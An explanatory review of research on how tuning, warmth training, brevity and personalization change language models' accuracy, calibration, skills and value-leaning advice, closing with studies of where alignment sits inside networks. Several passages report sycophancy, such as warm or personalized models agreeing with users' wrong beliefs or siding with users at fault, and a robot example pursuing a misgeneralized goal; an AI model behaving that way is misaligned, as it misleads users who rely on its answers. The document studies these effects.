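Tuning can also damage calibration, the match between how confident a model is and how often it is right. Suppose a model gives one answer a probability of 70% and another 30%, and on questions like this the first answer is right 70% of the time. If people slightly prefer the first answer, so that it earns 0.2 more reward, and β is again 0.1, tuning raises its probability to about 95%. The model still favours the same answer, so its accuracy stays at 70%, but it is now overconfident.

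Shapira and colleagues cite studies in which calibration got worse during tuning. A developer may be able to correct this by checking how often answers given with 95% confidence are right and adjusting the reported figure. This works only if the model still tends to report higher confidence for correct answers than for incorrect ones. A user deciding whether to trust a diagnosis needs the corrected figure, and without it the model is less useful to her even though tuning has not reduced its knowledge.

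### Predicting what people will do

In March 2026, Shapira and colleagues tested whether tuning also makes models worse at predicting human behaviour. They compared 120 pairs of models, each made up of a base model and a version that its developer had tuned as an assistant. They gave the models records of games that people had played, and the models assigned a probability to each possible next move, such as accepting or rejecting an offer. They then checked how closely these probabilities matched 10,050 real decisions. They excluded pairs in which either model gave too little probability to the permitted moves or neither predicted people reasonably well.

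| What the models had to predict | Pairs where the base model did better | Pairs where the tuned model did better |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining over several rounds | 75 | 4 |
| Persuasion over 20 rounds | 32 | 4 |
| Price negotiation | 25 | 1 |
| Repeated cooperation and coordination games | 81 | 13 |
| Games played only once | 14 | 57 |
| Choices between lotteries | 28 | 62 |

Base models won 213 to 22 in the games with several rounds, but tuned models were better at predicting single decisions. The advantage also shifted from tuned to base models within games. In the first round of bargaining, tuned models won 61 to 32, but from the second round on, base models won 82 to 4.

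Shapira and colleagues think that tuning teaches a model how people ought to behave. People often do roughly what the textbook recommends when they make a single simple decision. Over several rounds, however, they bluff, hold grudges and punish unfair offers, and annotators would be less likely to approve of this behavior in an assistant's answers. If someone asks an assistant how her landlord will react to a third low offer, it might therefore predict a more reasonable reaction than she will get.

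They argue that the tuned models still have the relevant knowledge, because general forgetting would have made them worse at everything. But forgetting can be uneven. Qwen, for example, lost points in mathematics but gained them on TruthfulQA. The tuned models might have forgotten how people retaliate but kept what they knew about textbook games.

The attempts at recovery don't support the argument either. When Shapira and colleagues told both models in each pair to predict what a human would do, base models still won 105 to 3 in bargaining and negotiation. Using the same prompt format for both models reduced the base models' overall lead only to about 5 to 1. A little fine-tuning on human decisions would be a better test, but they did not try it. Most of the tuned models were trained on example answers as well as preferences, so the result may not be due to preference tuning alone.

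### Warm models

Users often prefer a friendly assistant. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (*Nature*, 2026), Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher tested whether making a model friendlier affects its accuracy. They fine-tuned five models, from Llama-8b to OpenAI's GPT-4o, on 3,667 answers from real conversations. GPT-4o had rewritten the answers to sound warmer, with instructions to keep the meaning and the facts the same. The models learned by imitating these answers, so this was not preference tuning, but it trained them towards a trait many users like.

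The warm models made more mistakes than the originals on all four main tests. Their error rate rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on TruthfulQA, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and other disinformation, and 4.9 on trivia. The average rise was 7.4 points, and it grew to 11.9 when the user's message expressed sadness. When users stated a wrong belief, such as that London is the capital of France, the warm models' error rate was 11 points higher than the originals'.

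The warm models did about as well as the originals on two general benchmarks, MMLU and GSM8K, except that Llama-8b lost 8.6 points on MMLU. A developer who checked only those tests would have concluded that four of the five models were as good as before.

Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on cold (direct and emotionally neutral) versions of the same answers. These models did about as well as the originals or better, so fine-tuning in itself was not the problem. Asking the original models to be warm, without training them, produced a smaller and less consistent drop in accuracy. A request can't erase knowledge from the weights, so at least that drop came from a change in how the models used what they knew.

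Given their MMLU scores, the trained models had probably also kept most of their knowledge and were putting less weight on accuracy. Ibrahim and colleagues interpret the results this way, but they did not test whether a prompt asking for blunt facts, or further training, would restore the models' accuracy. Llama-8b's lower MMLU score, however, suggests that it may have lost some ability.

### Short answers

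A preference for short answers can reduce accuracy far more. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B is a small model that works through problems in writing before it answers. On problems from the 2024 AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition, it wrote about 12,600 tokens per problem and got 30% right. Zhu and colleagues trained an extra layer on short solutions, and at λ = 1 the model wrote about 800 tokens per problem and got 5% right.

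The model reasons in the text it writes, so writing less leaves it less room to reason. At λ = 0.25, it wrote nearly as much as before and got 25% right. At λ = −0.33, which pushes it away from short answers, it wrote no more than the original model but got 33% right.

Shorter answers can also come with better results. Another group trained the same small model by reinforcement learning on 40,000 mathematics problems. Their version, DeepScaleR, wrote about 8,500 tokens per problem and got 37.5% right, so it was both briefer and more accurate than the original. It had learned to leave out text that didn't help it reach the answer, while the model trained on short solutions had learned to copy their length. (DeepScaleR still wrote ten times as much, so the two are not equally brief.)

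### Making an ability usable

Preference tuning can also make a model much more useful. Qwen2.5-7B lost 9.5 points in mathematics, but at the trained strength its win rate on Arena-Hard, a test that compares models' answers to difficult requests, rose from 8.3% to 45.1%. Another language model judged the answers, so the win rate depends on what tends to please as well as what is correct.

Much of this improvement may come from ability the model already had, which is how Lambert explains the higher scores of OLMoE Instruct. But a person asking a question can't use knowledge that appears in one response out of fifty.

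### New skills or sharper old ones?

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning can go further and create new abilities. Their debate is about training with verifiable rewards, where a program checks each answer and gives a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The reward depends on correctness instead of human preferences, but the training works in much the same way.

Both sides use a measure called pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If the chance of success on a problem is p at each attempt, the chance of at least one success is

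1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a base model solves problem A 30% of the time and problem B 2% of the time. After training, it solves A 90% of the time and never solves B. The average over the two problems is then:

| Attempts (k) | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 45% |
| 8 | 55% | 50% |
| 128 | 96% | 50% |

The trained model is much better for someone who wants one good answer. With enough attempts, the base model solves more problems.

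*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that training made models more likely to solve a problem on the first attempt but reduced the share of problems they could solve in many attempts. This held for mathematics, coding and problems that include pictures. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when both had 128 attempts. In another experiment, training raised the success rate on the first attempt from 26.1% to 42.5% but lowered the share of problems solved within 256 attempts.

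A base model could get some answers right by luck, so Yue and colleagues read its reasoning on the hardest school mathematics problems it had solved. For 24 of the 25 problems, at least one attempt reached the answer by correct reasoning. The base model also assigned fairly high probability to the trained model's solutions. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training made existing skills more reliable but narrowed the range of problems the model could solve.

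They tried two ways of keeping or restoring that range. First, they made the trained model choose its tokens more randomly, until its answers were as varied as the base model's. It solved slightly more problems than before but still fewer than the base model, so a lack of variety didn't fully explain the missing solutions. They also tried adding a small penalty during training for moving away from the starting model. The model then succeeded on its first attempt about as often as without the penalty, but it solved far fewer problems in 128 attempts. Such a penalty therefore doesn't guarantee that a model keeps its less common skills.

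Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives*, argue that improving a model's existing skills can give it new ones. If a problem has five steps and a model gets each one right 30% of the time, it solves the whole problem about 0.24% of the time (0.3⁵). If training raises its accuracy on each step to 70%, it solves the whole problem about 17% of the time (0.7⁵), so it can now solve a problem it almost never solved before, without having learned any new step.

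Wang and colleagues tested this with invented algebraic systems that the models could not have memorized. In one, the model combines two three-letter sequences by adding the alphabet positions of their corresponding letters, counting from A = 0 and returning to A after Z. Combining A, C, Z with B, B, C gives B, D, B. They trained models from three families on single operations like this one, then tested them on chains of two to five operations.

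The base models failed some of these chains in all 128 attempts. After training, the models solved 22.6% of those chains at least once in eight attempts, with an average success rate of about 60% on the chains they solved. But the Llama and Gemma models got worse at some single operations they had previously done well. The training rewards the average result, so a model can get worse at one skill if the same change improves its results more elsewhere. Wang and colleagues did not test how easily the weakened skills would return.

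Much of the disagreement is about how many times a model must fail before we can conclude that it lacks an ability. A model with a 0.24% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has about a 27% chance of solving it at least once in 128 attempts, and about a 99% chance in 2,000. Yue and colleagues looked through 2,048 attempts at some of the hardest questions, and by that standard the model probably had the ability already. An ability that shows up so rarely is of little use to a student who needs help with her homework tonight.

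The two groups also used different tasks. Wang and colleagues trained models to do the separate steps of unfamiliar problems, while Yue and colleagues mostly used ordinary mathematics and code, where the base models had already seen much similar material. Both results can be right. Yue and colleagues also leave open whether more training would eventually take a model beyond what its base model can do. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) claims in its title that training that follows a curriculum can do this.

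Distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's worked solutions, is less disputed. Yue and colleagues found that a distilled model solved clearly more problems than its base model, however many attempts the two models had. If a developer uses a stronger model's answers to teach an assistant what users want, the assistant may also pick up new skills.

### Leaving something out on purpose

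In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot deliberately made a model less capable. According to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, the company removed cyberattack material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro before releasing the weights. This cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. Baptista (2026), in *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, reports that the decision came amid growing fears that AI could make hacking much easier.

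By removing the material, Moonshot let its own values determine what the model learned as well as how it behaved. It could instead have taught the model to refuse requests for help with attacks, which would have changed what the model was inclined to do, but people who have the weights can train refusals away. Moonshot intended the lower score, unlike an alignment tax, which is a side effect.

The model still scored far above its predecessor, Kimi K3, which got 33%. Maier (2026) writes in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the two models share a base and differ mainly in their later training, with the newer model getting much more reinforcement learning across hundreds of kinds of task. Most of the rise in hacking skill therefore remained after the removal, probably because someone very good at writing and testing software already has much of what an attacker needs.

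Moonshot promised to publish the weights by November 4. Anyone could then fine-tune Kimi K3.1 Pro on a small amount of the missing material and measure how long its score takes to return to 90.5%. If that took only an afternoon, the removal would do little to stop a determined attacker.

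## Does adapting a model to one user make it less accurate?

Personalization takes a model that was preference-tuned on many people's judgements and adapts it to one person, usually without changing its weights. This often makes the model less accurate on questions of fact. The loss can be as small as one percentage point, but the model can also lose most of its correct answers if the prompt contains past conversations that resemble the question and an instruction to rely on them.

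### Profiles, stored conversations, preferences and steering

Some ways of adapting a model to a user change only the text the model reads. The simplest method is a written profile, a few lines about the user's age, job, health or tastes that the system adds to every prompt. A system can also store past conversations and copy the ones most similar to a new question into the prompt. It finds them by turning the question and each conversation into a list of numbers and comparing the lists. Or the user can state a preference, such as for short answers.

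Steering leaves a model's weights the same and changes its activations, the lists of numbers that each layer produces as the model processes text. Engineers can add another list of numbers to the activations to push the output towards a trait such as caution. Anyone who runs the model can switch the steering off. Some developers instead train small adapters, one for each user or trait, and these are just as easy to remove.

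Adding a user's profile to the prompt doesn't change the model's weights, so any resulting loss of accuracy is a loss of performance, not capability. The loss still affects a user whose assistant always includes the profile, but developers can fix it by changing how the model uses the profile, without teaching the model anything new.

### A retired police officer asks about GDP

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, tested the effect of user profiles that were irrelevant to the question. Each profile had ten attributes, including age, profession, health and emotional state. The questions came from GSM8K (mathematics), MMLU (knowledge) and CSQA (common sense). On the three models they tested this way (Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5), adding a profile lowered accuracy by up to 4.3%. They had reworded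 the questions to sound like conversation, so that a model might be more likely to use the profile. Accuracy might fall less on plainly worded exam questions.

Most of the unnecessary personal remarks did not make the answer wrong. When a user asked what GDP measures, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave a correct definition, then compared GDP to crime statistics because the user's profile described a retired police officer. A student who asked about balance sheets got a correct explanation, followed by a suggestion to contact her college's counselling service.

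A language model rated 13 models on how well they avoided such remarks, with 100 meaning they made none. Adding a profile lowered Claude Haiku 4.5's score from 100 to 12, but GPT-5.4 mini's only to 97.3. Stored conversations without a profile made almost no difference to either score, perhaps because the system first checked whether a question called for them.

Much of this behaviour was easy to suppress. Wang and colleagues told the models to check, before answering, whether the personal information was necessary. With both a profile and stored conversations in the prompt, this instruction raised Claude Haiku 4.5's rating from 15.6 to 91. The model was already able to identify police work as irrelevant to GDP, but it mentioned police work by default.

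### Asking for short answers

*Benchmarking and Improving LLM Robustness for Personalized Generation* (Okite, Deng et al., 2025) tested how preferences that users might state themselves affect accuracy. The study paired multiple-choice questions from three benchmarks with relevant preferences, such as a wish for concise explanations. It then measured each model's "breakage rate", which is the share of the questions it answered correctly without a preference that it got wrong with one. The rate was about 5% for GPT-4.1 and Llama-3.3-70B, 11.5% for GPT-4o mini and 26% for Mistral-7B.

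The breakage rate counts only losses. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 questions right, and a preference makes it lose 4 of those but gain 4 others. Its breakage rate is 5%, although its accuracy is the same as before. Okite and colleagues also report how much the two sets of correct answers differ:

variation = 1 − (questions right both times ÷ questions right at least once)

In the example this is 1 − 76/84, or about 9.5%. For Llama-3.3-70B it was above 8%, which implies that the model gained at least about half as many correct answers as it lost, so its accuracy fell by less than the breakage rate suggests. Some of the lost answers may also have been lucky guesses.

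A preference for brevity can make a model less accurate when it needs to work through a problem in writing. Okite and colleagues found that preferences for concise answers could lead a model to skip steps that a complex question required. Zhu and colleagues saw the same problem in a small model they trained on short solutions. But on TruthfulQA, where the questions are mostly short and simple, preferences for clear and concise answers reduced accuracy the least. Preferences for more context or practical examples reduced it more, and Okite and colleagues suspect that these led the models to overthink. On MMLU they found no consistent pattern.

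For most models, irrelevant preferences, such as a user's taste in films, reduced accuracy about as much as relevant ones, such as a request about how to write the answer. Llama-3.3-70B lost 5.6% of its correct answers with a relevant preference, 5.5% with irrelevant ones and 6.9% with a mixture. Part of the loss therefore probably comes from any change to the prompt. The scoring also adds to the loss, because the models had to state the letter of their chosen option and were less likely to do so when the prompt contained a preference.

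Okite and colleagues recovered most of the lost answers by having the model first answer without seeing the user's preference, then edit its answer to suit the user. This cut Llama-3.3-70B's breakage rate from 5.6% to about 1%. The method suits questions with one right answer, but it is less suited to a vegan's question about what to cook for dinner, because the first answer, written without her preference, may be a meat dish.

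### Answers taken from the user's history

*When Personalization Misleads* (Sun, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) reports much larger losses. The researchers gave models the stored conversations of 500 simulated users and asked two kinds of question. Some were about the user and required the history. Others were about the world, chosen because they resembled the user's conversations, which did not contain the answers. The table shows the percentage of correct answers when the system fetched relevant conversations, before and after a correction the researchers developed.

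| Model | Facts, before | Facts, after | Personal questions, before | Personal questions, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.8 | 80.4 | 35.6 | 34.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 40.4 | 79.2 | 35.6 | 33.6 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 30.0 | 80.0 | 38.8 | 36.0 |

The scores before the correction are not a good guide to everyday use. The researchers instructed the models to answer from the relevant chat history, which did not contain the answers to the factual questions. A model that followed this instruction and replied that the answer wasn't in the history would have been marked wrong. Accuracy also fell steadily as the researchers added more of the history to the prompt.

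Sun and colleagues explain the errors by an overlap inside the model. If h is the model's internal state without the history, then with the history it is

h′ = h + v

where v is the shift that the history causes. Imagine a state with only two numbers, the first of which measures how strongly the model favours the true answer. A shift of (0, 0.8) changes the answer's style and leaves the fact alone. A shift of (−0.6, 0.8) changes the style by the same amount but also weakens the fact. Sun and colleagues think that personalization usually produces shifts of this second kind, because the directions for personal and factual information are not at right angles.

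As evidence, they compared the final layer's activity with and without the history. The activity differed more when the personalized answer was wrong than when it was right. But they averaged the activity over all the words of the answer, and a wrong answer contains different words from a right one, so some of the difference would appear whatever caused the mistake.

The correction works at one layer near the end of the network. A small classifier reads the internal state and estimates the probability that the history is doing harm. If the estimate is above a threshold, the method subtracts v, which restores the state the model would have had without the history. Otherwise, it nudges the state towards facts or personal information.

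Most of the benefit seems to come from ignoring the history at the right moments, since a version that used only the small nudges raised Llama's factual score from 8.8 to just 31.2. The classifier learned from factual questions that the model got wrong because of the history and personal questions that the history helped it answer. It may therefore have learned to recognize whether a question is about the user, which would be useful but would not require any overlap between directions.

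Sun and colleagues also simulated teaching, without human participants. Small language models played students and asked larger ones about facts the students didn't know. Students with a personalized teacher were 10.5% less accurate on average. But the ordinary teachers had instructions to explain in detail, step by step, while the personalized ones had instructions to answer concisely from the chat history. The instructions alone could explain the whole difference.

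### When the user believes a wrong answer

A user's opinion about a question can lower a model's accuracy more than a profile of the user does. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (Kelley and Riedl, 2026) tested nine models on 499 philosophy questions and 500 law questions, most with ten options. When the user claimed to believe strongly in one of the wrong options, accuracy fell by an average of 14 percentage points in philosophy and 15 in law. When the prompt also described the user's background and personality, the drops were 15 and 16 points.

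In philosophy, the description made no significant difference to how often eight of the nine models agreed with the user's mistake, and in law the same was true of seven. Mistral Small 3.2 agreed with the mistake less often when given the description (57.2%) than without it (67.8%).

"No significant difference" does not rule out a small effect. With 500 questions in each condition and agreement near 50%, only a gap of about 6 points or more would be significant, so a loss like the 4.3% that Wang and colleagues found could go undetected in any one model. Averaging over all nine models is more informative and gives an extra loss of about one point. Kelley and Riedl did not test the description without the stated belief, so their results don't show how a profile affects answers when the user states no belief.

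Personal information made more difference when there was no correct option to choose. Kelley and Riedl had a language model compare pairs of answers, one written with a description of the user and one without. In debates, it judged the personalized answer more open to the user's opinion in 70.4% of pairs. They also tested one model with a neutral passage about Washington, DC, in place of the description. This had no such effect, so the extra text alone was not the cause.

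But when users asked for personal advice, the personalized answers were more likely to question how the users had framed the problem. Kelley and Riedl suggest that a model takes on a role to fit the conversation, and that personal details strengthen the role. A model acting as an adviser would use those details to find a better diagnosis, while one acting as a debating partner would use them to find common ground.

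They also tested the models on disputes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, choosing cases where other readers had said yes. Personal details did not change how much blame the models gave the user. But Wang and colleagues, using the same forum, found that Gemini 2.5 Flash sided with users who were clearly at fault 67.5% of the time without a profile, and that adding the profile raised this by 19.5%.

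The difference may come from how the studies described users. Kelley and Riedl assigned descriptions at random and rewrote each dispute in neutral language. Wang and colleagues' profiles could include the user's emotional state and stated preferences, which would give a model more to agree with.

### Comparing an answer with a reference

In *The Personalization Paradox*, Movidi and Russell (2025) report that personalization can improve an answer while lowering its score. They built an assistant for university students on Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. The assistant looked up university documents and, in some versions, the student's own record. They compared ten versions on 12 questions and scored the answers against one reference answer for each question.

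With personalization, the answers' average similarity in meaning to the reference answers fell slightly, from 0.848 to 0.841 on BERTScore. Their faithfulness, or how well the retrieved documents support them, rose from 0.655 to 0.711. Movidi and Russell argue that the lower similarity reflects a flaw in the measure. If a student asks how many credits she needs to graduate, the reference answer might be 120. An assistant that knows she already has 90 could tell her she needs 30 more, which is more useful to her but less like the reference answer.

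The evidence that reasoning improved is weaker. Movidi and Russell combined faithfulness with three similar measures into one reasoning score, and used a statistical model to separate the effects of each feature. Putting personal data in the prompt lowered this score by 0.106. A prompt describing the assistant's role offset part of the loss, and using personal data in the document search as well offset a little more. Even with all three features, the effects of adding personal data to the prompt sum to

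−0.106 + 0.041 + 0.005 + 0.044 = −0.016

which is close to zero but still not a gain. With 12 questions and one model, the experiment is better evidence about scoring than about reasoning.

### Why the results differ

The five experiments gave models different information about the user and asked them to do different things with it.

| Source | What the prompt contained | What the model had to do | Result |
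|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | An irrelevant profile | Answer reworded test questions | Accuracy down by up to 4.3% |
| Okite and colleagues | A relevant preference | Choose an option and suit the preference | 5% to 26% of correct answers lost |
| Sun and colleagues | Conversations on similar topics | Answer factual questions from the history | 8.8% to 40.4% correct |
| Kelley and Riedl | A wrong belief, with or without a description of the user | Reply with a single letter | Down 14 to 15 points without the description, 15 to 16 with it |
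| Movidi and Russell | A student's record | Advise the student | Less similar to the reference, better supported by documents |

Personal information seems to reduce accuracy most when it looks relevant but isn't. A model can easily ignore a user's police career when answering an arithmetic question. It has more trouble ignoring an earlier conversation about the film director in the question, particularly when the prompt includes an instruction to use that conversation. A user's stated belief is even more closely related to the question because it includes an answer.

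The form of the answer also affects accuracy. Kelley and Riedl's models could write only one letter, so a profile could not shorten their explanations or fill them with advice. Okite and colleagues' models had to satisfy a preference and choose an option in the same reply. Either task might be easy alone, but a model can do worse when it has to combine them, as with the block towers that Everitt and colleagues used to test goal-directedness.

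The results disagree partly because the studies use different measures. The change in accuracy reflects the net effect of gains and losses, while the breakage rate includes only losses. A similarity score doesn't distinguish helpful changes from mistakes. A proper comparison would require running the same models on the same questions with each kind of personal information and scoring them in the same way, which none of these researchers did.

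### Steering a model towards a user's values

It is hard to tell what someone values from a profile of her job and age. Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, adapted models to users' values directly. They used a 19-value version of Schwartz's basic values, which includes achievement, caring and tradition. They chose 152 value profiles, as different from one another as possible, from those of 959 Americans who had filled in a questionnaire about these values. They then used language models to help write 1,501 dilemmas in which two values conflict.

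For each dilemma, their system multiplies how much the user cares about a value, compared with her own average, by how relevant the value is (0, 0.5 or 1). Suppose a user has to choose between a promotion abroad and staying near her ageing parents:

| Value | Importance to her | Relevance | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Achievement | 1.2 | 1 | 1.2 |
| Tradition | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| Personal security | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.15 |
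| Caring | −0.4 | 1 | −0.4 |

The system picks the two values with the highest products, achievement and tradition, for the model to favour. The prompt also lists caring as a lower priority for this user.

Poole and Jahanbakhsh then compared several ways of getting Llama-3.1-8B to act on such a profile. One language model rated which values each answer expressed, and another rated the answer's logic from 1 to 5. They measured how well the answer's ranking of the relevant values matched the user's with a rank correlation, which is 1 if the two orders are the same, 0 if they are unrelated, and −1 if they are opposite.

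| Method | Match with the user's values | Logic |
|---|---|---|
| No personalization | 0.13 | 4.00 |
| Age, gender, politics and ethnicity in the prompt | 0.13 | 3.95 |
| All 19 values in the prompt | 0.29 | 3.64 |
| Selected values in the prompt | 0.37 | 3.81 |
| Selected values, plus steering of activations | 0.48 | 3.16 |
| Selected values, plus a trained adapter for each | 0.52 | 3.41 |

Demographic details did not help, so a system that infers a person's values from her age and politics may be no better than one that has no information about her. A full list of her values worked less well than a short, relevant one and lowered the logic score more. This fits the other evidence that models handle irrelevant personal information badly.

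The strongest personalization methods lowered logic ratings the most, but the drop was smaller in people's ratings than in the language model's. When 52 people rated a sample of the answers, their average rating fell from 4.10 without personalization to 3.88 with adapters, while the language model's average for the same sample fell from 3.97 to 3.41. The human ratings are not a firm standard either, because people who rated the same answer agreed only slightly more than they would by chance.

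People also noticed less personalization than the correlations might suggest. They rated the two favoured values 0.19 points higher on a scale from 1 to 6 when the prompt included the selected values.

### Users whose values run against the defaults

Models matched some users much better than others. The match was best for people who put caring, tolerance and the welfare of others first, and worst for those who prioritised what Schwartz calls self-enhancement values, such as achievement, status, power and wealth. Poole and Jahanbakhsh suspect this is because developers train models to be cautious and considerate of others, so advice in favour of ambition goes against the model's defaults. They did not test this explanation, for example by repeating the experiment on a base model.

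They describe self-enhancement as the hardest group of values to steer towards, but their figures suggest that the starting point matters more than resistance to steering. They sorted users into 19 groups by their most important value. The average match in a group ranged from −0.04 to 0.24 without personalization, and from 0.41 to 0.61 with adapters and selected values. The group that ended lowest gained 0.45, more than the 0.37 gained by the group that ended highest, but it had started lower.

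The gain also shows that the model can write advice that suits these users better than its default advice. The low match without personalization therefore largely reflects the model's tendencies rather than its ability. The remaining gap is harder to explain. Stronger steering might close it, or the model might be less skilled at arguing for ambition because it has had less practice.

The same question applies to the logic scores. When the researchers steered the model with selected values, answers tailored to self-enhancement and to independence and novelty averaged 2.78 for logic, compared with 3.16 for all answers. Even when the researchers changed only the prompt, these answers scored 3.68, compared with 3.86 for answers tailored to more social values. Poole and Jahanbakhsh think the language model that gave the scores was partly penalizing the values, despite instructions not to. If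 so, a developer who uses such scores to improve a personalized assistant could push it back towards the default values and see the change as an improvement in logic.

In practice, an ambitious user gets advice that leans towards other people's priorities. She may not notice, because the advice will be polite and sensible, with no sign that it would suit somebody with different values better. She can partly correct for this by naming the two or three values that matter to the decision, which worked better than giving the model her whole profile.

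Developers may want to keep some of this resistance. A user who values power over others might ask how to make an employee afraid to leave, and a model that adapted to him perfectly would help him do it. But they have no such reason to let a model steer a user away from a promotion she wants.

Values that run against a model's defaults can be common. Many people care a great deal about achievement, and a model may serve them badly because of it. Someone with unusual values could have a further problem, because the list of 19 values may not include what she cares about. A user whose life revolves around a religious rule about food might appear in the profile as someone who values tradition, and get advice that respects tradition in general but breaks the rule.

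### When is a personal answer wrong?

Some questions have the same answer for everyone. If a user believes that 17 + 25 is 43, an assistant that agrees with her is wrong, even if she likes the answer. For other questions, the right answer depends on who is asking, as with the student who needs 30 more credits. Marking that answer wrong because the reference answer is 120 would be a grading error. But telling the student 40 would be false, and a low similarity score can't distinguish that answer from the correct one, because both differ from the reference.

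When Wang and colleagues reversed users' stated preferences, so that someone who had favoured option A now favoured option B, the model's answer switched to the opposite side in 94.8% of cases. That switch is right if the user asks which of two phones would suit her, but wrong if she asks which has the longer battery life.

An accurate answer can also leave out advice the user would find useful. Wang and colleagues asked AI models for advice on behalf of 50 imaginary people, and listed the suggestions that would be useful to each. Over repeated attempts, GPT-5.4 mentioned 87.4% of the useful suggestions without a user profile, but only 34.2% with one. The missing suggestions suited the user, so they weren't the kind that personalization is meant to remove. The models left out different suggestions depending on attributes such as gender, age and health, and a user has no way of knowing from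 the answer that something is missing for that reason.

Asking users whether they are satisfied would not catch such failures, or mistaken beliefs that the assistant has confirmed. A better check is to ask the model the same question with several user profiles, after deciding whether the correct answer should depend on the profile. If it shouldn't, any change in the facts the model states is an error. Otherwise, the examiner needs a reference answer for each user, which could mean writing 1,200 answers instead of 12 for Movidi and Russell's 12 questions and 100 simulated students.

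## Are goals and abilities stored separately inside a trained model?

Some AI agents have one learned part that predicts the world and another that scores outcomes. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) gives the example of PlaNet. Its transition model predicts how an action would change its surroundings, and its reward model predicts how much reward the new situation would bring. To choose an action, PlaNet generates many sequences of actions, predicts where each would lead, adds up the predicted rewards and refines the most promising sequences.

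Suppose an engineer builds the courier robot this way. Every customer in its training had a red doormat, so its reward model scores "parcel on a red doormat" instead of "parcel at the right address". A better transition model raises the robot's chance of reaching the mat it is heading for from 50% to 90%. On a street where only the neighbour has a red mat, the neighbour then gets 90% of the parcels instead of 50%. Ngo and colleagues make the general point that improving the transition model can make an agent with a biased reward model pursue the wrong goal more competently.

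Even in this design, the two parts may depend on each other. The online essay *[Advanced Intro to AI Alignment] 2. What Values May an AI Learn?* describes an imaginary chatbot with a model that predicts the user's response, an actor that proposes replies and a critic that scores them. The critic receives the model's internal activity as well as its predictions, so if further training changes how the model represents the world, the same critic might give different scores. According to the essay, a separate critic is still an advantage because engineers at least know where the system's goals are.

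A language model has no such critic. It uses the same weights to recall facts, do arithmetic and decide how to treat a user, and nobody wrote down a goal for it. Ngo and colleagues think a single network could still represent outcomes and plans internally. They cite agents in a simple car-racing game that learned to predict the results of their actions, although their training only rewarded good driving. They consider it an open question how far existing networks plan towards internal goals. Researchers investigate this by comparing models before and after tuning, or by changing a model's internal activity and observing the effects.

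### Swapping activity between two models

In *Alignment Is Localized* (Chaudhury, 2025), a technique called activation patching shows which layers of a small model matter most to the effects of tuning. The experiment used Meta's Llama-3.2-1B, which has 16 layers, and the version that Meta had tuned to follow instructions. It worked like this:

1. Take a prompt with two answers, one that people preferred and one that they rejected.
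2. Run both models on the same text and record each layer's activations.
3. Replace one layer's activations in the base model with the tuned model's.
4. Calculate how much this raises log p(preferred answer) − log p(rejected answer).

Across 80 pairs of answers, patching had the largest effect in the middle of the network, around layer 8, and little effect in the early and late layers. Chaudhury then tested whether the effect was low-rank, meaning that a few directions could account for it. Similarly, a car on a straight road has both a latitude and a longitude, but its distance along the road is enough to locate it. In layer 9, patching only the four main directions of the tuned model's activations had about the same effect as patching all of them (161.6 on average, compared with 160.3).

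This suggests that a small change in the middle of a network can alter which answers it favours. The result doesn't show that goals and abilities are separate, because Chaudhury did not test whether the same directions affect arithmetic or factual knowledge. The paper also gives two figures, about 15% and 98.6%, for how much of the variation in activations the four directions contain. If the second is right, we should expect them to reproduce the effect.

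It is also unclear what kind of tuning produced the difference, because the paper presents the result as a finding about preference tuning but describes the tuned model as trained on example answers. The experiment covered only one pair of models with about a billion weights each, far fewer than leading models have.

### Is alignment superficial?

In 2023, Chunting Zhou and colleagues proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis. They suggested that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities by predicting text, and that alignment mainly teaches it which format to use when answering users. As evidence, they turned a base model into a good assistant with only 1,000 examples. If the hypothesis is right, tuning a model to a user's values should leave its abilities almost unchanged.

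Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, tested this by training only the last step of Meta's Llama 2 base models to imitate the tuned versions. That step turns a model's internal activity into probabilities for the next token. The table shows the percentage of mathematics problems solved and the percentage of answers that were both true and informative.

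| Model | Mathematics, 7B | Mathematics, 13B | Truthfulness, 7B | Truthfulness, 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 3.7 | 6.6 | 34 | 23 |
| Base model with new last step | 14.0 | 22.6 | 66 | 55 |
| Fully tuned model | 23.0 | 32.4 | 68 | 71 |

The new last step removed toxic and unsafe answers as completely as full tuning did. On average, it produced 58% of full tuning's gain in mathematics and 78% of its gain in truthfulness.

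In one problem, the model had to find the total cost of several dozen pastries. The base model added the prices per dozen and ignored how many dozen the customer bought. With the new last step, it worked out the cost of each item correctly, $204, $160 and $330, but gave the total as $894. The fully tuned model gave the correct total, $694. A change of style led the model to work step by step, which was enough to get most of the problem right. Chen and colleagues conclude that alignment is partly superficial but also involves reasoning and the use of context.

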